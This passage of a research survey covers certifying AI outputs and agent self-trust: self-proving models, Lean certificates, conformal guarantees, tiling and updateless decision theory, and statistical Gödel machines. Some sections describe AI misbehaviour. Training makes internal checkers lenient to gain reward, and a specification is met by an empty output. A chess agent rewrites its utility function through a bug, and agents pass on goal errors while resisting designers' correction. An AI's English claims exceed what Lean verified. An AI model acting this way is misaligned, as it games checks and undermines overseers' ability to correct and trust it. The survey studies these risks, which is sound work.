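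Amit and colleagues prove that the expected success rate reaches 1 − ε after N training steps if

N ≥ 4C²B²L² / ε².

Here C is the largest number of tokens the prover sends in a conversation, B bounds the size of the parameters of some good model, and L bounds how sharply the model's log-probabilities change with its parameters. Doubling the length of the proofs quadruples the overall bound. The theorem also assumes that the probability of reproducing an honest record is a concave function of the parameters, so training can't get stuck at a merely local peak. Neural networks generally violate this assumption, so the theorem does not guarantee that a real training run will succeed.

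Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback needs no honest records. The model interacts with a copy of V, and training makes the interactions that V accepts more likely. The model must already succeed occasionally, or there would be nothing to reinforce. Amit and colleagues left the convergence of this method to future work.

Paradise, one of the method's inventors, sees "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", a common way to train reasoning models, as the same method in practice. He points out that the verifiers used so far have rarely been provably sound. An unsound verifier may still help train a better model, but its acceptance of an answer is not a reliable certificate.

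### The greatest-common-divisor experiment

Amit and colleagues tested the idea with a small transformer of 6.3 million parameters. It received two numbers up to 10,000 and had to give their greatest common divisor y along with two whole numbers, z₁ and z₂, as a certificate. V accepts if y divides both inputs and

z₁x₁ + z₂x₂ = y.

In Paradise's example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ are 92 and 78, the answer y is 2, and the certificate z₁, z₂ is −11 and 13. V checks that 2 divides both inputs and that −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2. Any common divisor of the inputs also divides z₁x₁ + z₂x₂, which equals y, so no common divisor can be larger than y. V therefore never accepts a wrong answer, so its soundness error is 0. The whole exchange is a single message from the model to V.

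The table gives the results on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With plain Transcript Learning, the model gave the right answer but failed to prove it on 38.5% of pairs. Reinforcement learning started from a model that succeeded only 40% of the time. This training took four million steps, compared with 100,000 for each version of Transcript Learning.

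In the most successful version, the model first wrote some steps of Euclid's algorithm, the classical method for finding the divisor and the certificate. Training included only the first few steps for each pair, but the model also proved some answers that required more steps.

The experiment shows that a network can learn to produce certificates, but it isn't a useful application because Euclid's algorithm is fast and always right. The method also requires a separate model for each task, and someone has to design a sound verifier first.

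### Typed certificates for language-model pipelines

No one has a sound verifier for a claim such as "this diagnosis is correct". Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, therefore leaves the language model unverified and certifies the computations that use its output. Each certificate is a record in the proof assistant Lean, whose type specifies the data and proofs it must contain.

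A certificate is valid if Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts it and the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and on assumptions that the certificate lists by name. The second condition is necessary because Lean has a placeholder that stands in for a proof of any statement. Koomullil's library has 22 types of certificate. Its assumptions include five that mathematics cannot remove, such as the assumption that a language model has correctly split an answer into separate claims.

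One type compares an answer with its sources. A language model splits the answer into weighted claims, and another model scores how strongly each source passage supports or contradicts each claim. The system releases the answer only if the supported claims have enough total weight and the contradicted claims, including any that sources both support and contradict, have little. If sources support 19 of 20 equally weighted claims and contradict the other, a score that counts only support would be 95%, but a system with a 2% limit on contradicted claims would block the answer. The certificate proves that the system applied this rule correctly to the scores, but the scores may be wrong.

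Koomullil ran four pilots:

- **Contradictions.** On questions from the HotpotQA benchmark, the system caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of good answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block at least 26.6% of good answers to catch them all. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses in earlier versions of this pilot, so an independent repeat would be valuable.
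- **Rewording, in two pilots.** A search system represents text as a list of numbers, which ought to change less when someone rewords the text than when they change its meaning. This held for only 20–30% of short, deliberately difficult queries, but for 98–100% of long paragraphs.
- **Agent actions.** In a test file system, an agent could act only after Lean had checked the action's preconditions. This blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, and it blocked no legitimate deletions or similar actions. The target was 95%.

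The certificates for agent actions use no axioms, so their proofs are as secure as Lean proofs can be. The system still let through a third of the unsafe actions because the preconditions did not cover them.

### What remains to be trusted in a machine-checked proof

The same limitation applies when an AI system finds a new theorem and supplies a Lean proof. A mathematician doesn't have to trust the AI system or follow its argument, but still has to trust the kernel and confirm that the formal statement means what it should. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so Lean will accept a proof that there are two different natural numbers a and b with a − b = 0, such as 3 and 5. The proof is valid, but a reader who assumes ordinary subtraction will misunderstand what it proves.

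The formal statement needs particular protection when a model is trained to satisfy a verifier. Suppose a specification requires only that a program output a list in increasing order. A program that always outputs an empty list meets it without sorting anything. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a system that rewards a model for code that a program verifier accepts. The model cannot change the specification. The researchers audit both the specification and the submitted code, and the audit can override the verifier's result.

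Proofs about verifiers also have limits. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves that an interactive proof based on sum-check is sound, with the central part checked by computer. The proof assumes that the verifier picks its challenges at random. The program in use computes them from the messages exchanged so far, and the paper does not prove that they are random enough, so none of its results apply to that program as shipped. Applying them would also require trusting the program's arithmetic library, compiler and operating system.

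### Conformal certificates for repeated answers

Labelled examples can support a statistical guarantee even where no one can write a formal specification. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) asks a model the same question several times, for example ten, and ranks the different answers by how often they occur.

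Frequency alone is not evidence that an answer is right. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, asking more often only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The method therefore also uses n questions for which someone has labelled the acceptable answers. For each, it records the rank of the first acceptable answer, or infinity if the model never gave one. To limit the error rate to α, it sorts these ranks and takes the one in position

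k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled questions and an error rate of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest rank is 2, the system should report its two most frequent answers to each new question.

The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the new question is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that their order carries no information, its rank is equally likely to fall in any position among all n + 1. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. So with probability at least 1 − α, the reported set contains an acceptable answer or the system warns that it may not. The guarantee does not depend on how good the model is, but a worse model needs larger sets.

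The warning can be uninformative. When the system has to report two answers, it issues the warning for every question on which all ten samples agree, because it has no second answer to add.

Mouzouni summarises each model's performance on a task as a reliability level, which is the number of labelled questions on which the most frequent answer was acceptable, divided by n + 1. Across five models and five benchmarks, this ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on the general-knowledge test MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. These are estimates rather than guaranteed minimums, and the lower limits at 95% confidence were 1.5 to 8.5 points below them. Using another language model to judge the answers would have been a poor substitute for labels, because a judge that Mouzouni tested approved 38% to 94% of the wrong answers it was given.

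The guarantee holds only on average, over questions like the labelled ones. Suppose 90% of questions are easy, and the reported set contains an acceptable answer for 95% of the easy questions but only 45% of the hard ones. The overall rate is still 90%, but a user with a hard question has a 55% chance of getting a set with no acceptable answer. The guarantee fails if someone picks questions to exploit the model's weaknesses, or if the developers update the model after calibration, so approving a successor requires further tests.

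### The calibration conjecture

A system's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. For instance, if it gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence each, about 800 should be correct. Koomullil conjectures that no system can prove that its own scores are calibrated without labelled data from outside or an assumption about how its answers relate to the truth.

The informal argument is that a system without labels has only its questions, answers and scores. These could be the same whether 800 of the answers were right or only 500. A proof based on them alone would apply in both cases, but its conclusion would be false in one.

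This is convincing for questions about the outside world, but a system that computes greatest common divisors could check its own answers with V and use the results as labels. Koomullil's version of the conjecture excludes systems with access to the true probabilities, but it needs to specify whether running a sound verifier counts as such access.

According to Koomullil, a proof of the conjecture would first need a formal model of the sequence of inputs, scores and outcomes, including what it means for calibration and test cases to be exchangeable. It would then have to show that no function of the scores alone can recover how often the answers are correct. Koomullil has done neither yet. Conformal calibration is consistent with the conjecture because it uses labelled data and assumes exchangeability.

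### Models that check their own reasoning steps

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied an internal verifier in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*. A single network proposes each step of a calculation and then labels it right or wrong. If the label is "wrong", the network tries the step again. The label is the only evidence for the step, so there is no separate certificate for others to check.

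Three probabilities describe such a network in their simplified model:

- μ, that a proposed step is right
- e₋, that the network rejects a right step
- e₊, that the network accepts a wrong step.

With unlimited retries, the probability that an accepted step is right is

μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊].

This is greater than μ exactly when e₋ + e₊ < 1, so checking helps whenever the labels are better than random guesses. For example, if μ is 0.8, e₋ is 0.1 and e₊ is 0.3, an accepted step is right about 92% of the time, and the chance that a ten-step calculation is completely correct rises from 11% to 45%. If e₋ and e₊ were both 0.6, an accepted step would be right only 73% of the time, which is worse than the 80% without checking.

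The condition is easy to meet, but it ensures improvement only on average. It doesn't limit the chance that a particular accepted answer is wrong, whereas the soundness of V does. The simplified model also assumes that the error rates stay the same when the network retries a step. In practice, a rejection may be a sign that the network doesn't understand the problem. Yu and colleagues show that, in that case, the network must reject fewer correct steps for checking to help.

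They trained transformers of 1, 4 and 16 million parameters on multiplication and Sudoku, using labels from a rule-based checker. On harder problems of the kinds seen in training, checking improved accuracy for the two larger sizes but not reliably for the smallest. One of the smallest models rejected so many correct multiplication steps that checking helped little. Letting the network undo earlier steps helped in Sudoku but not in multiplication. A wrong Sudoku board often breaks a visible rule, whereas finding an error in a half-finished multiplication requires redoing the earlier work.

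Yu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers in multiplication. Accuracy improved on problems like those in training but hardly changed on longer ones. The networks rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones. Rejecting a correct step uses up one of a limited number of attempts, so training could raise the reward by making the network more lenient without making it better at finding errors. In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, training can't make V more lenient because V is not part of the model.

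## 2025 to 2026: trust as having no wish to change the successor

In the multiplication experiment, training made the networks' internal verifier more lenient. An agent that can edit its own code might make such a change itself if it expected to benefit. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues therefore define trust by what an agent would want to change.

An agent-moment is an agent at the moment of a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other, it doesn't prefer to. This trust is always relative to a stated set of possible modifications. For example, a heating controller could fix tonight's temperature at 18 °C now, or leave the choice to tonight's version of itself. If it expects leaving the choice to its later self to be at least as good, it trusts that later self relative to that one modification. A design tiles if earlier agent-moments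 trust later ones relative to modifications that could break the design.

The proof-based agents of 2013 had to meet a stricter standard, under which a parent had to establish that whatever its successor proved about the safety of an action would be true. Under the new definition, the parent only compares expected utilities. It can expect its successor to make mistakes and still trust it, as long as no available change has a higher expected utility. This comparison doesn't need the principle "if A is provable, then A", so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it. Demski writes in a comment under *Seeking Collaborators*, his call for people to work on tiling, that he has lost interest in the proof-based approach. He thinks results about probabilities can be strong enough, with solutions that look less suspicious. He would also rather show that a system as a whole has some safety property than prove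 a safety statement about every action.

The two agent-moments need not belong to the same agent, so a person can trust an AI system in this sense, and an AI system can trust people. A system that trusts people has no wish to interfere when they try to shut it down.

### Updateless decision theory

An agent that follows a standard decision theory can still want to change its later self. The usual example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all of this.

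Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10. An agent that takes the result into account will refuse, so before the toss it would like to rewrite itself to pay, which means it doesn't trust its later self.

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), also from 2009, removes this conflict. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, and calculates expected utility with the probabilities it had before it observed anything. If q is the probability of being asked for money, paying is worth 100(1 − q) − 10q dollars. This is positive when q is below 10/11, so with a fair coin the agent pays.

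UDT agents don't always ignore evidence. Suppose the coin is biased, every bias is equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. Demski and colleagues compare two versions of the game:

- On tails, Omega asks what the agent would have done after seeing these particular practice tosses. The agent should then estimate q from them, and pay only if q is below 10/11.
- On tails, Omega considers every set of practice tosses the agent might have seen, and gives it $100 with a probability equal to the overall chance that it would have paid. The agent should then always pay. Tails has an overall probability of ½, so being willing to pay after a given set of tosses gains $50 times the probability of that set, and costs at most $10 times that probability.

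So a UDT agent uses a piece of evidence when Omega's prediction also takes that evidence into account.

Dai proposed two versions of the theory, which differ in what the agent chooses. A policy is a table that assigns an action to every possible observation, and u is the agent's utility.

- UDT 1.0: after observation o, take the action a with the highest E(u | I do a when I observe o).
- UDT 1.1: find the policy π with the highest E(u | my policy is π), and follow it.

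UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can act differently in a game with two buttons. An agent presses a red or a green button, forgets the press, learns that it is on its second try, and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 compares complete plans and chooses green twice. UDT 1.0 considers one press at a time. If the agent thinks the other press is red with probability r, its expected payoff is $5r for red and $10(1 − r) for green, so red is better when r is above 2/3. An agent that expects itself to press red will therefore press red both times and get $5.

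Such an agent has a reason to modify itself. If r is 0.8, for example, pressing red is worth $4 and pressing green is worth $2, but a device that pressed green now and forced the agent to press green next time would be worth $10.

### Two simple theorems

To state their theorems, Demski and colleagues separate what an agent does from how it brings this about. A self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a certain way to some other observation. Each such action has an imitation that looks the same from outside but doesn't change the agent. For example, a robot might pretend to alter its own circuits with a soldering iron instead of actually altering them. To construct a policy's effective version, they replace each self-modifying action with its imitation and write the forced responses directly into the policy's table. The effective version has the same outward behaviour as the original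 policy but no self-modification.

Theorem 1 assumes only Policy Fairness, which means that policies with the same effective version have the same expected utility. The environment may punish an agent for walking east, but not for the programming language it runs on. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, since an environment could otherwise punish agents for staying as they are. Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy, because the effective version of any such policy is just as good.

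Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every action in advance, so there is no separate later decision for the agent to trust. The theorem therefore doesn't address the Vingean principle, under which a parent should be able to approve a successor without predicting its particular actions.

Theorem 2 is about UDT 1.0 and adds a second assumption, Policy Coordination. Policy Coordination says that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then after every observation, that policy's action must look at least as good as the agent's own action. Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. Suppose it strictly preferred one, m, to every ordinary action after some observation. The agent's policy would then include m. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of that policy is equally good, so by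 Policy Coordination its action after the same observation looks at least as good as m. That action is ordinary, which contradicts the strict preference for m.

The two-button game violates Policy Coordination. Pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but an agent that expects itself to press red judges each green press to be worse than a red one. Demski and colleagues object that the theorem derives self-trust almost entirely from the assumption that the agent considers its own decisions good, and that nothing in the agent's decision procedure explains why it should.

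### The third theorem, step by step

Theorem 3 replaces these assumptions with ones about how the agent reasons. Consider a robot that chooses a van in the morning and a route at noon. In the morning it could also take the small van and weld its navigation system to one setting, so that at noon it has to take the motorway. Call this self-modifying action m, its imitation m̂, and the response it forces r. Write:

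- U(x) for the expected utility if the agent does x now
- U(x, y) for the expected utility if it does x now and y later.

Here x ranges over present actions that are not self-modifying, and y over later actions. The theorem also needs two descriptions of a later action. "Joint" means whichever y is in the best pair of x and y. "Single" means whichever y has the highest expected utility when the agent considers y alone, which is how UDT 1.0 will choose at noon. The agent may know that its later action will fit a description without knowing which action that is.

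The theorem has five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** A self-modifying action forces exactly one response, to an observation other than the present one, and that response is not itself self-modifying.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Modifying is worth the same as imitating the modification and then giving the response it would have forced.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** If the agent makes its best present choice and later does whatever fits "joint", it expects at least the value of the best pair. ("Argmax" is the mathematical name for the option with the highest value.)
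- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that "joint" and "single" describe the same action.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it always does what UDT 1.0 selects.

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. The proof is a chain from the value of m to the value of the best ordinary action.

| Step | Value | Why it is equal to or at least the line before |
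| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | U(m) | – |
| 1 | = U(m̂, r) | Fine-Grained Fairness. By Limited Self-Modification, r is the only forced response |
| 2 | ≤ max over x of U(x, r) | m̂ is one of the ordinary actions x |
| 3 | ≤ max over x and y of U(x, y) | r is one of the later actions y |
| 4 | ≤ max over x of U(x, "joint") | Faith in Joint Argmax. By Limited Self-Modification, the two observations differ, as this assumption requires |
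| 5 | = max over x of U(x, "single") | Action Coordination |
| 6 | = max over x of U(x) | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

For the robot, welding is worth as much as pretending to weld and then taking the motorway (step 1). That is worth no more than the best combination of van and route (steps 2 and 3). Taking the best van and choosing the route at noon is worth at least as much as that combination (step 4), because the calculation at noon will select the right route (step 5). The robot already knows that it will do this calculation, so the last condition adds nothing (step 6).

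This theorem satisfies the Vingean principle, since the robot doesn't need to know which route it will take. It still excludes the two-button game, where "joint" describes green and "single" describes red for an agent that expects to choose red.

### The value of a choice not yet made

In step 4, the agent must value an option described only as "the one my later calculation will select" at least as highly as it values that same option under its own name. An agent that hasn't finished the calculation may not do this, even though the best option is by definition at least as good as every other.

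Suppose that with the small van, which is the best one, the robot's probabilities make the motorway worth $70 and the coast road $60. The robot can value welding by considering the motorway alone, so welding is worth $70 to it. But it hasn't worked out which route the noon comparison will select, and it gives each a 50% chance, so leaving the choice open is worth only $65 to the robot and it prefers to weld.

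Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle, because the agent has to judge its later choice as well as if it already knew what it would choose. The assumption also sets only a lower limit on how good the agent expects that choice to be, so overconfidence is enough for trust. For example, a robot that wrongly expected $90 from its noon decision would satisfy the assumption.

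The theorem has other limitations. The agent has to form expectations about its own expectations, and the 2013 framework for probabilities that refer to themselves is impractical to compute. The formalism also assumes that every modification is certain to work. Demski and colleagues think a later theorem could allow much larger modifications, but not every modification. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because at any finite time it has seen only some of the consequences.

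They hope to build a more realistic version on logical induction, but this is difficult for two reasons. First, UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything. Second, an agent can change its mind just by thinking, so its policy has to cover every set of beliefs it might reach. A sentence that lists all of tomorrow's prices is far longer than any the market has priced today.

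Sam Eisenstat's unpublished proposal assigns prices to these long sentences so that each day's price changes become an ordinary probabilistic update on the new price list. The constraints still allow a market that assigns probability 1 to tomorrow's prices being the same as today's. Demski and colleagues therefore expect to need further constraints, and only conjecture that a tiling theorem will follow.

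### Learning what later choices are worth

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers this problem for agents that face the same decisions many times. It first weakens the assumption that causes it, so that leaving the later choice open may be worth up to ε less than the best pair. The agent can then prefer a modification by at most ε, because the error enters at step 4 and the remaining steps are equalities. In the robot's case ε would be $5, the amount by which it prefers the weld.

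The next task is to make ε shrink. The paper uses a learning agent from work by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer. This agent estimates the value of each pair of actions and must keep testing any pair whose estimated value exceeds what the agent currently earns. Its average shortfall from the best pair tends to 0. The paper also bounds the errors from steps 5 and 6 by the probability that the relevant descriptions refer to different actions.

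However, this learner chooses both actions of a pair together. It would handle the two-button game, but only because it resembles UDT 1.1 there. The learning result doesn't cover trust between separately made decisions, which was the reason for moving to UDT 1.0. To justify step 5, the paper at first also requires one present action to be best whatever the agent does later. This condition excludes the two-button game, in which the best press depends on the other press.

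Another difficulty is that the agent learns the values only of pairs that it keeps choosing. The last version of the argument therefore adds a commitment to try every pair infinitely often, but more and more rarely. This removes the requirement that one present action always be best. It also lets the agent practise an imitation followed by the forced response, without ever making the modification. But this practice improves the agent's estimate of the modification only if its estimates already treat the two as equal. The original form of Fine-Grained Fairness ensures this because it concerns the agent's own expectations, but the paper applies it to the true values.

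Even if these gaps were closed, the guarantee would apply only to an average over rounds. An agent could strongly prefer to modify itself in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on while its average preference still tended to 0, and any one of those rounds would be enough for a permanent modification.

The paper also claims that its learning conditions are necessary for tiling as well as sufficient. It shows only that, without them, an upper bound on the agent's wish to modify itself stays large. That doesn't establish necessity, since the wish itself could still be small or absent. This gap doesn't affect the result about ε, which limits how much an agent's misjudgement of its later choices can harm its self-trust.

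### When one reasoner should defer to another

Philosophers have studied when a person should let someone else choose for them, which is close to the question in step 4. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) starts from a theorem in *Deference Done Better* (Kevin Dorst and colleagues, 2021). A principal values an agent if, for every set of options, letting the agent choose has at least as high an expected payoff as any fixed option. In Demski's terms, the possible modifications are those that force the agent to take a particular option, and the principal wants none of them.

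If the two share the same payoffs, the principal values the agent exactly when she totally trusts it. This means that for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E(X | the agent expects X to be at least t) ≥ t,

where E is the principal's expectation. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors has the same form, with a future price in place of the agent's expectation.

Suppose a machine has fault a or fault b, and its owner thinks they are equally likely. She gains $1 by ordering the right repair and loses $1 by ordering the wrong one, so her expected gain from either order is $0. A mechanic will be 80% sure of a if the fault is a, and 90% sure of b if it is b. He will order the right repair in both cases, so leaving the choice to him is worth $1. Total trust can also be described in terms of accuracy. According to *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023), Dorst and colleagues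 showed that a person totally trusts an expert about some quantity exactly when she expects the expert to be at least as accurate about it as she is.

Total trust is no longer enough when the agent may have different goals. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal who would delegate every decision to the agent must agree with its preferences between actions once she learns its beliefs and goals. If she would delegate only a narrower set of decisions, she may still disagree with it. In their example, a ticket pays $1 if it rains, and the principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will say either 60% or 40%, but she believes it is underconfident, so that rain is certain if it says 60% and impossible if it says 40%. Before she hears the agent's estimate, she expects to do at least as well by letting it decide whether to buy the ticket as by deciding herself, whatever the price. But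 if the ticket costs 90 cents and she hears the agent say 60%, she will want to overrule it, because she would buy the ticket and the agent would not.

Demski now applies this approach to logical inductors. MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes this work in *Abram Demski*. One inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, another represents progress in AI, and he asks when the first should trust the second. He has given updateless decision theory a lower priority to model something closer to what happens at leading AI companies.

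The proof that a logical inductor trusts itself doesn't carry over directly to one inductor's trust in another, because it relies on a trader that buys and later sells in the same market. Each inductor has its own market, and a trader in one can't sell at the other's prices, so trust in another inductor needs a different justification.

In *What comes with cheap math?*, Demski describes two months of work on this problem with Anson Berns. They translated the results of *Deference Done Better* into the language of logical induction, which gave them a criterion of trustworthiness, and then examined particular proposals against it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the mathematics and checked it in Lean. Demski had not yet read the Lean proofs or the statements they prove, and he had several times found large gaps between what the AI claimed in English and what Lean had verified. Until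 someone compares the formal statements with the English ones, the proofs don't certify the conclusions Demski cares about.

He also says the model leaves out updatelessness and self-fulfilling predictions, such as a forecast of a bank run that causes one. He adds that it covers only what developers should train an AI system to aim for, and does not show that the trained system will aim for it.

### Leaving a bad successor alone

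An agent that doesn't want to change its successor may have poor judgement or poor goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues had already studied when an agent wants to modify itself. Their examples show how bad a successor can be even when the agent doesn't want to change it. They compare three agents, each of which can replace its own policy or utility function at any time.

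| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later actions to follow | Attitude to self-modification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have by then | Its present policy or the new one | Wants to adopt an easier goal |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The new policy | Makes only harmless changes |

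In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug. The bug lets the agent send a command that changes its utility function so that every outcome counts as perfect, and the hedonistic agent sends it. The realistic agent doesn't, because it foresees that its later self would stop trying to win, and it judges that future by its present goal of winning.

The ignorant agent does not foresee that a modification will affect what it does, so it values every modification equally and might even damage its own circuits. It still trusts every successor under Demski and colleagues' definition, because it never strictly prefers a modification. The hedonistic agent, by contrast, distrusts a successor that would play good chess for the goal its designers chose.

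In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard showed that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain will not modify itself at all. Everitt and colleagues point out that this holds for ignorant agents too. Their theorem drops the requirement of a strict gain. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it adopts later will also act optimally by the original utility function, in the situations that actually arise. But the agent has to calculate what each new policy would do, so this theorem falls short of the Vingean principle in the same way as Theorem 1.

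"Optimally" here means according to the agent's initial utility function. If the designers made a mistake in that function, an agent that trusts its successors will pass the mistake on to them, and each version will resist the designers' attempts to correct it.

Everitt and colleagues also warn that a realistic agent may remove its own habit of exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relies on its learning agents being committed to exploring. The paper's theorem doesn't show whether they would keep that commitment, because it considers only modifications that force a single response. Any restriction on the allowed modifications makes trust easier to achieve, and an agent that can make no modifications trusts every successor, however bad.

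## 2025 to 2026: statistical certificates for successors

An agent that can't prove a successor is better can still run both versions on the same tasks and compare their scores. But the scores depend partly on luck, so an agent that proposes hundreds of changes to itself and keeps each one that raises its score on a small test set will keep some that have no effect or make it worse. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to p-hacking, in which a researcher repeats an analysis until some result looks significant.

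The Gödel machine avoided the problem by accepting only proven improvements. In *SGM*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), which replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement. They revised the theory and replaced the main experiments in September 2026.

### A certificate with an error budget

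SGM keeps one version of a program in use, the incumbent, and tests one proposed replacement at a time. Let μₖ be the true average gain of the kth candidate over the incumbent, on a score fixed in advance. A certificate at level αₖ is a set of test results that passes a rule with this property:

if μₖ ≤ 0, then whatever happened before attempt k, the rule accepts with probability at most αₖ.

The levels make up an error budget. If they always add up to at most δ, then

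Pr(the machine ever adopts a candidate with μₖ ≤ 0) ≤ δ.

The proof uses the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. Let Fₖ be the event that the machine adopts candidate k although μₖ ≤ 0. If μₖ is positive, Fₖ can't happen, and otherwise its probability is at most αₖ. Therefore

Pr(F₁ or F₂ or …) ≤ Pr(F₁) + Pr(F₂) + … ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ δ.

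The attempts don't have to be independent. This matters because the machine designs later candidates in the light of earlier results.

With δ = 0.05, the levels could be 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and so on, each half the one before. The first three add up to 0.04375, and the total stays below 0.05 however many tests the machine runs. If it instead ran 40 independent tests at the usual 5% level, all on worthless candidates, it could have an 87% chance of accepting at least one.

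Stricter levels require more evidence, but the amount grows slowly. Suppose each comparison gives a difference between −1 and 1, and the candidate's average gain over n comparisons is 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, then allows acceptance at level α if n is more than 2 ln(1/α) / 0.1². The first test needs about 740 comparisons, and the tenth, whose level is about 0.00005, needs about 1,990.

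The budget limits how often the process goes wrong. But if few candidates are improvements, most accepted changes may still be bad. Similarly, many accepted answers from a poor self-proving model may be wrong.

SGM can also use certificates that work like a series of bets. In one version, the balance starts at 1, grows by 20% when the candidate wins a comparison and shrinks by 20% when it loses. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the balance doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.025, the machine can accept the candidate as soon as the balance reaches 40. A candidate that wins 62.5% of comparisons typically reaches 40 after about 120 comparisons. One that wins only 55% will usually fail, because with 20% bets its balance tends to shrink slightly.

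The 2025 algorithm carried the balance over from one candidate to the next, so winnings from a good candidate could have helped a bad one pass. In the revised experiments, the balance resets to 1 for each candidate.

### What the guarantee depends on

The objective has to stay the same. If the machine first rewarded speed and then accuracy, a program could become faster but less accurate, then more accurate but slower, and end up where it started, even though each step had a valid certificate. If the objective is fixed, the theorem implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every new incumbent scores higher than the last.

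Each test also needs fresh data, drawn after the machine has fixed the candidate. It may draw from the same pool of examples each time, even if some examples recur, as long as the draws are new and random. The certificate then covers performance on that pool, which may differ from performance in use. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) more strictly requires a change to raise the expected reward on the tasks users bring.

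The machine has to install exactly the program it tested, and candidates must not be able to alter the test. SGM's gate must therefore be an outside verifier.

Even when all this holds, the certificate covers only an average score, so a change that raises the average can still cause a rare disaster. The original Gödel machine also had to show that a rewrite was worth more than continuing to search, taking later rewrites into account. SGM doesn't make this comparison, so it might adopt a small improvement that makes larger ones harder to find.

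### What the experiments found

In one experiment, the program computes integrals numerically, and each change alters how finely it divides the interval. Wu and colleagues used only 36 integrals, all with known answers, so they could determine whether each change really helped. They simulated 2,000 sequences of changes. When answers had to be accurate to 0.001, a machine that relied on a brief screening test adopted a harmful change in 76.5% of sequences. SGM did so in none, and its final programs solved 77.66% of the integrals, compared with 75.82% for the screening machine, but it used 8.9 times as many comparisons. A machine that confirmed each change at a fixed level, without a shared budget, also adopted no harmful changes and used slightly fewer comparisons than SGM. When answers had to be accurate to 0.0001, even the screening machine adopted no harmful changes, so the extra testing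 brought no benefit.

The budget made more difference in simulations with 40 rounds of artificial candidates. SGM adopted a non-improvement in 0.15–0.20% of sequences, compared with 3.35–3.95% when every test used the 5% level. Almost all of the difference came from changes that had no effect, so SGM prevented very little harm. It also missed improvements. When no available gain was larger than 0.10, SGM accepted 0.32 improvements per sequence, compared with 1.30 at the fixed level. By the tenth test, a gain of 0.10 had a 4.6% chance of passing. No test with the same level and limit of 512 comparisons could have raised that chance above 14.6%.

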